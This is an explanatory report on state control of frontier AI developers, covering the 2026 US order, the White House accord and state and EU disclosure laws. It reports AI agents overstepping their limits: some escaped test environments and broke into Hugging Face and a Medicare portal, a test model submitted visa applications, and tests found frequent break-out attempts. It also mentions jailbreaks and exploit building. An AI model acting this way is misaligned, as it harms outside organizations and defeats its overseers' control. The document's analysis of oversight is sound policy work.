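# How governments could control frontier AI developers: from regulation to security-state arrangements

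## What it means for a state to control an AI developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Only a handful exist, and most are American: OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google, Meta and xAI build rival systems. State control of such a company means that public officials have a say in decisions its managers would otherwise make alone, such as what to train or when to release it. Control can range from slight, as when a company has to report a test result, to complete, as when the state takes the company over.

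Governments have long controlled other industries in all these ways. They license nuclear power stations, vet the staff of arms makers, and have at times owned railways and car companies. These controls fit an AI model awkwardly because it is a very large file. A thief can copy it and leave the original in place, and the same copy can help one customer repair a network and another break into it.

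### Where a state can take hold

A government can intervene at seven points in a model's life, which roughly follow the order of a developer's work.

The first thing a state can control is compute, meaning specialized chips and the data centers that house them. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of these chips running for weeks or months. Few companies design them and few own large enough data centers, so a government that wants to count, ration or deny compute has only a few firms to deal with. Staff are also scarce, and a state can vet them, restrict their travel or, at the extreme, hire them itself.

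The next stage is training, in which the developer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until the model performs well. Much of the later training works by trial and reward, and it produces agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. A government can require the developer to give notice of a large training run or to get its approval. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model without paying for the training, so a state might set rules for guarding them or take custody of them.

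Developers use a model inside the company well before the public sees it. They test it, let it write code and use it to help build its successor. Outsiders know least about this stage. The developer then releases the model to the public. It can offer access through an app or programming interface and keep the weights on its own machines, or it can publish the weights, which cannot be reversed. In the last stage, customers use the model. A state can forbid some uses or some customers, and as a customer itself it can press for uses the developer would rather refuse.

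A measure that applies at one stage of a model's development may not affect the others. For example, a ban on releasing a model does not stop someone from stealing its weights a month earlier.

### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

How much control a measure gives the state depends on more than which point it affects. Five questions help assess this, and they apply to every form of control, from a voluntary promise to a state takeover.

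1. Who decides? It may be the company, an official, a court, or several of them in some unclear mixture.
2. About which of the seven points do they decide?
3. Who can see the work? Officials cannot judge a model they have never tested, and the public cannot judge officials who test in secret.
4. What follows a refusal? A company that says no may face bad press, a fine, a lost contract or a compulsory order.
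5. Who owns the result, meaning the company's shares and profits and also the weights?

People often confuse the first question with the last, assuming that the owner must be the one who decides. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats this as the main confusion in the debate, and instead emphasizes custody of the models, authority over their release and the final right to decide. Two American cases support this view.

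In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares in the chipmaker Intel at $20.47 each, a 9.9 percent stake for about $8.9 billion. Intel said the stake was passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, and that the government had agreed to vote with the board. The stake therefore gave the government no formal control over Intel and no more information than other shareholders get. Intel may well listen to the government, which writes its export rules, but the government had that influence before it bought any shares.

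Anthropic shows the reverse. The US government owned no part of the company when, on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent it a private letter about two of its models: Mythos 5, which only selected organizations could use, and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards for the general public. The letter required Anthropic to get permission before letting any foreign national use either model, including foreigners inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everybody. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards, and it considered the flaws found with the jailbreak minor.

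The Commerce Department lifted the restriction on June 30, after Anthropic promised to work with the government on standards for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). Investors had by then valued the company at $965 billion. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote in a post that his department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). His wording resembles that of a licensing decision, though Congress had created no license. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, and it remained unclear whether the law permits this use.

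Even here, it is a little too simple to say that the state decided. Press reports suggest that Amazon Web Services, the cloud company, first alerted officials to the problem. The Cairo Review describes a decision that cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and White House staff improvised together, with nobody clearly in charge.

### From regulation to nationalization

Five terms cover most of the forms that control can take. They differ mainly in how they answer the five questions. (Lighter than all of them is the bare promise, such as the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026.)

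*Regulation* means general legal rules that a company must follow while still making its own decisions. For example, a company required to publish a safety plan can expect a penalty if it doesn't, but it still chooses what to train and when to release it.

*Licensing* means that an activity is forbidden until a public body approves it. An official therefore decides on each model before its release, whereas a regulated company may release a model unless doing so breaks a rule.

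A *security-style arrangement* is control through the tools of defense and intelligence: staff clearances, secrecy, compulsory orders, protected sites, and military contracts. It differs from ordinary licensing mainly in who can see the work. A licensing body can publish its criteria and reasons, but competitors and the public have to guess at them when a developer receives a private letter that cites national security and explains little, as Anthropic did.

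*Nationalization* is the transfer of a company, or a controlling share in it, to the state. In the Intel purchase, the state acquired far less than a controlling share.

*Soft nationalization* is a state's growing control over AI developers through many separate measures, without ownership. Cheng and Katzke (2024), two AI governance researchers, present it as a forecast of what the US government would do and say they are not recommending it. They list thirteen groups of measures, each running from mild to severe. Oversight, for instance, ranges from monitoring to permanent government liaisons inside the company, and limits on development range from reporting to a ban. Their central claim is that the government will combine such measures as its security worries grow, and will turn to a full takeover only as a last resort.

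They give three reasons. First, American policymakers tend to believe that private competition produced the country's lead in AI and that a takeover would squander it. Second, a takeover would be extremely hard, since several of the companies are among the largest in the world and have integrated their AI work into the rest of their products. Third, lesser measures would probably meet the government's security aims.

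Most of the argument depends on the claim that lesser measures would be enough. If officials came to think that private ownership was itself the danger, for example because a company's managers could not be trusted with a weapon, reporting duties and liaisons would not satisfy them, and a takeover would seem justified despite its drawbacks. Cheng and Katzke allow for this possibility. In the most extreme of their three hypothetical scenarios, the government buys out a biotechnology startup whose AI has made it easy to design bioweapons.

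The forecast is also hard to refute, because its list begins with ordinary contracts and reporting duties, so almost anything a government does about AI can count as a step toward soft nationalization. Cheng and Katzke accept that the line between regulation and nationalization will blur. That is a reason to ask the five questions about each measure separately before judging the combined effect. Managers stay in charge under a reporting duty alone, but they may have very little left to decide if the state also approves their staff, rations their chips and holds a veto on the board.

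Events up to the autumn of 2026 fit the broad prediction. The American government has gained more say over frontier developers but has not taken over any of them. The Cairo Review considers soft nationalization already under way and expects it to proceed in stages. The government first gains visibility into developers' work, then grants permission with conditions, and then folds developers into defense operations. The Cairo Review also expects this process to advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. The Fable 5 letter looks much more like an improvised response than a package of measures chosen in advance.

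### Why governments became involved

Military advantage is the oldest motive for state control. A model that finds flaws in software can help an army or an intelligence service attack a rival's networks and defend its own. In June 2026, reports appeared that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Once armed forces depend on a model, they also care about the terms on which they get it. Anthropic had supplied Claude for classified government work but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such limits, and the dispute became public in early 2026. Both sides agreed that the state should have the model but disagreed about who decides how customers may use it.

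Governments fear the theft of model weights because a rival that steals them gets the model without paying for the chips, staff and training, and without whatever safeguards the developer had placed around it. Outsiders can't easily tell how far this fear has driven particular decisions. The Cairo Review raises the possibility that secret evidence of Chinese access to Mythos prompted the Fable 5 letter, but judges such evidence unlikely to have been a main cause. Rivalry strengthens both motives, and it can also make a government reluctant to slow its own companies down.

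Two break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 gave governments another motive for control, one unrelated to foreign enemies. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts a widely used platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills when they escaped the test environment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that they compromised an outside company's systems. The models responsible were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. The month before, an AI company's agents had broken into an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

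OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). It then paused new training for two weeks, monitored its agents more closely and isolated its test environments more strictly. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* links to a report that the company's investigation had found further escapes.

The harm came from use inside the company, so a rule that applied only to public release would not have covered it. A duty to report incidents would have produced no report for a week, because the company had not noticed the harm.

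### A model that can attack networks

A single example makes the forms of control easier to compare. A developer has finished a model that can carry out serious attacks on computer networks. The company wants to release it, both for the revenue and because the same capability helps defenders find security flaws before attackers do. A rival state wants to steal the model.

The attempted theft is an addition, but the rest is based on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and matching safeguards. It rates a model "Critical" for cyber risk if the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, or if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish. In early August, OpenAI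 said it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. On September 1, it said Astra was its first model to reach it.

In expert-led tests, Astra built an attack on a hardened web browser that let the model run commands on the underlying computer after the browser opened a single page. In a test on 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

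OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the Hugging Face episode. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and left openings to break into the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. In a separate set of attempts to trick the models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Other layers of protection would have to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra didn't refuse. These figures come from OpenAI's own tests, and good behavior in a staged test is weaker evidence than good behavior in real work.

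On this basis, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and set the terms of release. It began a phased release on September 3 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Only a small group of testers received the most advanced cyber functions; *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) also describes this limit. Vetted defenders were to get access later through a company program named Daybreak. The ordinary version refuses advanced tasks such as writing a working demonstration of an attack, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart (*Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*).

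The US government did examine Astra first. It has a voluntary process that can give officials access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. NDTV Profit reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company did not have to take part, "but we of course did it". The White House has not published the rules, and the AI Now Institute notes that only the participating companies know the details. When OpenAI announced that Astra was ready, it cited its own framework and did not cite any government approval.

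The state's influence had been much easier to see a few months earlier, with GPT-5.6. Ghaffary and Eastland reported that OpenAI, at the government's request, first limited that model to partners the administration had approved. Altman later spoke of "many changes" during the official review, in an interview quoted in Mint's *Sam Altman reveals OpenAI modified ChatGPT-5.6 after US government testing*.

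OpenAI set the terms of Astra's release, at least on the public record. It decided when to release the model and how customers could use it, and it kept the weights and the revenue. Officials could review the model for a limited time under unpublished rules. It is less clear what would have happened if OpenAI had refused the review. The review was voluntary, but less than three months earlier the Commerce Department had stopped a competitor's model with a letter, which OpenAI's managers almost certainly remembered. Later in September, the company held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that this, too, was OpenAI's own choice.

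## Company self-government and voluntary agreements with the state

OpenAI could set the terms of Astra's release because American law leaves most such decisions to a company's directors and managers. The board of directors appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and can dismiss the management. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care (they must inform themselves before deciding) and a duty of loyalty (they must not put their own interests first). Courts seldom second-guess directors who meet both duties. A board may therefore hold back a dangerous model if it thinks the delay serves the company in the long run, or release the model if no law forbids it, and outsiders whom the model might harm have no vote on the decision.

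Anthropic and OpenAI have both modified this arrangement. Each runs its business as a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in its charter and the interests of people affected by its conduct. The law does not set how much weight each interest gets. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they generally need to own at least 2 percent of the shares. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can also select a majority of the board, and at OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the board.

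A board that oversees an AI developer may have less power than its legal rights suggest. In November 2023, the nonprofit board that then controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's biggest investor. Within five days, Altman was back and most of the directors were gone.

### Safety frameworks and the pledge to pause

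Developers also write rules for themselves in safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first well-known one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. In it, the company pledged to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities.

Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, and if those rivals are less careful, the pause may make the world no safer. But a pledge to pause matters most when pausing would set the company back, and with several developers close together it nearly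 always will. Anthropic had made the pledge to itself and the public, so it needed nobody's consent to withdraw it.

In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for embedded evaluators (outside testers who work inside a developer), industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies, a commitment that would be harder to withdraw quietly, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators could see how a company uses a model before release, but its managers would still decide what to do with the findings and could presumably end the arrangement.

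### Promises to a government

In a voluntary agreement with the state, a company makes a promise that the law does not require and faces no penalty for breaking it. In July 2023, the Biden administration secured such promises from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, which agreed to test their models' security internally and externally, share information and develop ways to detect AI-generated content.

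The 2023 promises probably had some effect, though it is hard to measure. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* describes progress on security testing and weaker results on public reporting of what models can do. It leaves open whether the companies would have done the work anyway. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments. Only some explicitly said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

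### The order of June 2, 2026

The Trump administration nearly adopted stricter oversight before settling on a voluntary scheme. In early May 2026, it was reported to be considering an executive order that would make government review of new models mandatory. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* links the idea to Anthropic's Mythos. Trump was due to sign an order with a 90-day review window on May 21, but he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks had called him to argue that 90 days would slow American companies in competition with China. He signed the final version privately on June 2, with the window cut to 30 days, according to the law firm Taft's *President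 Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets up the review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, consults other officials and then decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and can work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

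The order's 30 days run up to release "to other trusted partners", which can come much sooner than the public release that most press accounts describe. Anthropic, for instance, announced in April that it would give Mythos to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defenses before wider release. Under the order's timetable, officials would examine such a model before those partners did. Officials' role in choosing partners may matter more than the 30 days, because it gives them influence over who can use a powerful model while few have access to it. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 to partners whom the administration had approved is an early example.

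Under the order, only cyber abilities count toward the designation, so a model that could help design a pathogen would escape it unless it also had strong cyber abilities. The order also has no procedure for cases where the tests alarm officials. The developer may release the model anyway, because Section 3 creates no power to stop it and expressly gives no authority for a mandatory license or permit. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, criticized the order for what it still allows companies to release.

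However, the order's clause against licensing covers only Section 3, and a later clause preserves the departments' existing powers. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its existing power over exports to send Anthropic the letter about Fable 5. The order therefore did not promise companies that officials would never stop them from serving their customers.

### A framework that almost nobody can read

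The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished on time. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that on August 3 an official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would attend a meeting about it the next day, but gave no details of its contents. Wang's (2026) *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* reports that the White House also withheld the test metrics and the date companies would start using the framework.

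*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the benchmarks and the thresholds for a covered model are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished. There is a fair case for classifying the benchmarks and thresholds, since a published test could show an adversary which attacks worry the government most and would let developers train their models to pass. Withholding the framework is harder to defend, because rules on how long a review lasts or who may attend it would hardly help a hostile intelligence service.

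OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the White House framework for testing AI models. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, were largely absent from the preview. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favors the big companies that have read the rules. A coalition from the left and right called for the framework's publication. The White House had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and does not seem to have done so since.

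### What government testers receive

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, had been testing unreleased models well before the June order. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it under agreements since 2024. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the older ones. Meta was not among the five companies.

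The agreements give testers access that ordinary customers don't get. CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. These versions are important because testers learn little about whether a model could write an attack when it refuses to, and a thief or a clever user may get past the refusals. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

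CAISI did not announce any power to delay a release. Its findings inform officials, and developers can use them to make what it calls "voluntary product improvements". The British government's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and has no power to block their release. In 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on both, so people outside government could see what the testers had tried. Outsiders can see much less of the NSA's classified benchmarks, though the order lets agencies share results with developers and researchers where appropriate.

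The American center also has a weak legal basis. Lawmakers have drafted bills to establish it permanently, but none had passed by May, according to Tom's Hardware, so a president can reshape it at will. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave up his Anthropic shares to become the center's director but lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic. Then the June order gave the NSA the job of designating covered models and left the Commerce Department's standards agency, which includes CAISI, a consulting role. In October the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

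### The White House accord

Trump announced his preferred term on September 29, the day he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which mainly designs chips. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI's testing in May, did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the two-page text as four layers of control. The first layer is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and use, and are supposed to keep it from breaking into systems. An internal team checks that those controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

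Banks and listed companies use much the same structure to catch financial errors. Applied to AI, it usefully covers training and internal use, where the summer's break-ins began. But all the reports go upward inside the company. None of the four layers requires anyone to send a report to the government or the public, or to stop work when an auditor finds a failure. The accord also doesn't set a maximum acceptable level of danger. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its own controls even when those controls are poor.

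Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The Associated Press noted that the companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures. The signatories committed to the steps whether or not Congress or regulators later turn them into law, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

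The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when administration officials met the companies again. According to a White House statement reported by Reuters (CNA, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place by December 31, 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The commitment on the board committee is weaker, as the companies only "will aim to" have it meet by January 31 to review compliance.

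The order of these dates is a little odd. The auditors arrive a month before the standards are due, so they may have a say in the standards that they will later audit against, or they may spend their first weeks with nothing firm to check. The companies choose the auditors and presumably pay them. Financial auditing has the same weakness, but there a public regulator inspects the auditors, and the accord creates no such inspector. (Some state laws now require audits of AI developers; these belong with the disclosure laws.)

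### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump named the officials who would oversee these arrangements. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal AI policy and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Kupor was previously a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. Hindustan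 Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists two outside participants, former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and David Sacks, who had helped stop the 90-day review in May.

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days to report to Trump (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The report is therefore due around February 12, 2027. It must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible downsides of too much regulation. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a separate study of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

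No new law or rule came up at the first meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But the same week, the four leaders warned AI companies that late notification of incidents and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, while Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the accord.

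Federal agencies published guidance on incidents that month. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten practices for when an agent gets around its controls without being instructed to. Under the guidance, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agent before it resumes work, and notify the government. These practices are also voluntary. The four officials had told companies that they would not tolerate late reports, but the guidance left reporting optional, so the warning's force came mainly from the offices the officials hold.

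### When refusing is expensive

An agreement can reasonably be called voluntary if a company that refuses it loses only the benefits it would have brought. The early testing agreements probably met this standard, since a developer that refused would have missed only some free expert testing and perhaps some goodwill. By late 2026 the standard is much harder to apply, because the government that asks for cooperation also buys from the companies, regulates them and can prosecute them.

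The government has shown that, as a customer, it can penalize a developer for refusing its demands. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March after the company refused to relax its limits on military use. Anthropic's renegotiated agreement with CAISI did not end this procurement dispute. TechTarget (2026) calls the June order "voluntary on paper" and suggests that companies with government contracts may be unofficially required to participate. A Pentagon official is building the incident-reporting system, and developers that hope to sell to the military will know that the same department designated Anthropic a risk.

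The accord's text has no legal force, but government regulators may be able to give it some, because the FTC can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. A company that advertises its commitment to outside audits and then hires no auditor might face an FTC case. The FTC would have to show that the promise misled customers, and nobody has tested this approach with the accord.

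The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. According to the National Law Review (2026), the task force's job is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, and it is also the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. It will write guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' compliance measures. If the guidance tells prosecutors to count the accord's controls as evidence of good conduct, a company without them will be worse off when something goes wrong, even though it has broken no promise.

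None of this proves that officials threatened anyone into signing. Influence also runs the other way. In the phone calls in May, three men got the government to cut its proposed review time by two thirds, and one of them now takes part in the task force's work. These "voluntary" agreements are bargains between large organizations that need each other. Smaller developers, and those who publish their models' weights, have less to bargain with and may have to live with rules they didn't help write.

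Self-policing has some advantages over legislation. Engineers at a developer know more about a new model than any official does, and they can change a control in days, whereas a legislature may take years. A rule written around last year's models could require the wrong test. Shri Narayanan, a computer engineer at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances room for innovation with regulation, and that the innovation includes work on safety. Zuckerberg defended it as a commitment by every major American lab to several layers of review. If the auditors do serious work, lawmakers can also build on it when they decide what to require.

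Critics reply that the companies' record shows their own controls can't be fully trusted. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without authorization, and OpenAI took a week to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at Narayanan's university, expects the consequences of such incidents to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the danger, since the public bears the harm from unsafe decisions. His argument also applies to a careful company, whose managers may want to wait but have no assurance under a voluntary accord that a competitor will do the same. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause for much the same reason.

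Representative Lori Trahan objected that the task force lacked a durable strategy backed by legislative authority. The 2023 commitments partly support her objection, since many signatories would not confirm them when the presidency was about to change hands. The task force's own charter also partly supports it, since, according to Hindustan Times, it proposes that the task force examine whether developers should be legally required to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their models' safeguards to the government.

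## Disclosure, audit and incident-reporting laws

California and the European Union already require developers to report certain incidents, while the White House task force is only due to study such a requirement. Under their laws, a developer keeps its profits and control of its decisions and model weights, but it must publish or file an explanation of how it manages risks, report serious incidents, and is accountable for false statements. Some newer laws also require an outside audit. A company that breaks these laws can be fined, unlike a signatory that breaks the White House accord.

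### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Suppose the developer with the network-attacking model is one of them. It must write and publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it guards unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. When it releases the model, it must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office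 of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Under SB 53, each company, rather than the state, sets its own safety thresholds and must comply with the framework it has written. A published promise is therefore legally binding for as long as it stays in the framework. A developer could still delete a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did from its own policy in February, if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

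The ban on materially false or misleading statements may constrain developers more, because it covers anything they say about catastrophic risk, not only what they say in their reports. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers or violations. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Lawful federal government activity doesn't count, so a spy agency's lawful use of a model falls outside the definition.

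Earlier drafts of the California law were tougher. One version, described in a California Assembly analysis, required yearly third-party audits from 2030, but the final law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosures, according to a later analysis from the Legislature.

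### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act applies from January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office for frontier AI in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must register with the office.

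Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law that requires independent audits from 2028. The audits close a gap in California's approach, where a company can publish a good framework but outsiders have little way of knowing whether staff follow it.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers developers anywhere in the world that put general-purpose models on the European market. They must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open models. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the EU threshold, or of learning that it will.

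A developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The duty to reduce risk goes beyond disclosure, since a developer could not meet it just by reporting honestly that its model was badly protected. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code gives them five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

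These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which is closer to the power of a licensing body.

### What a fine would cost

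For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, the maximum EU fine is €1.2 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. Whether that deters a breach depends on what the company gains from it. If neglecting its documentation would save the company €5 million, even a small chance of the maximum fine would outweigh the saving.

Fines are a weaker deterrent against releasing a model early. Suppose a new model would bring in €10 billion a year and proper risk reduction would delay it by three months. The delay would cost €2.5 billion in sales and, if half of that is profit, €1.25 billion in profit. The maximum fine of €1.2 billion would be €50 million less than that even if it were certain, and at even odds the expected fine is only €600 million. A company that considered only money would release early and accept the fine. This example assumes that the delayed sales are lost for good, which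 overstates the gain from early release, and it leaves out the damage to the company's reputation. The Commission's power to pull the model from the European market is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

American penalties are much smaller. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, which a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue earns in about 13 minutes. A fine this small works mainly by making the violation public and by giving the company's lawyers a reason to object beforehand.

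No frontier developer seems to have been fined yet under SB 53 or the EU's rules on general-purpose models. New York's law has not taken effect, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. The best-known accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026 from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI said it had complied, because it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute points to a weakness in laws that hold companies to frameworks they write themselves, since a company can benefit from vague wording.

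### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill would partly address this weakness. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the computing threshold and much of the structure of California's law, but a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so companies could no longer comply with just any plan they wrote.

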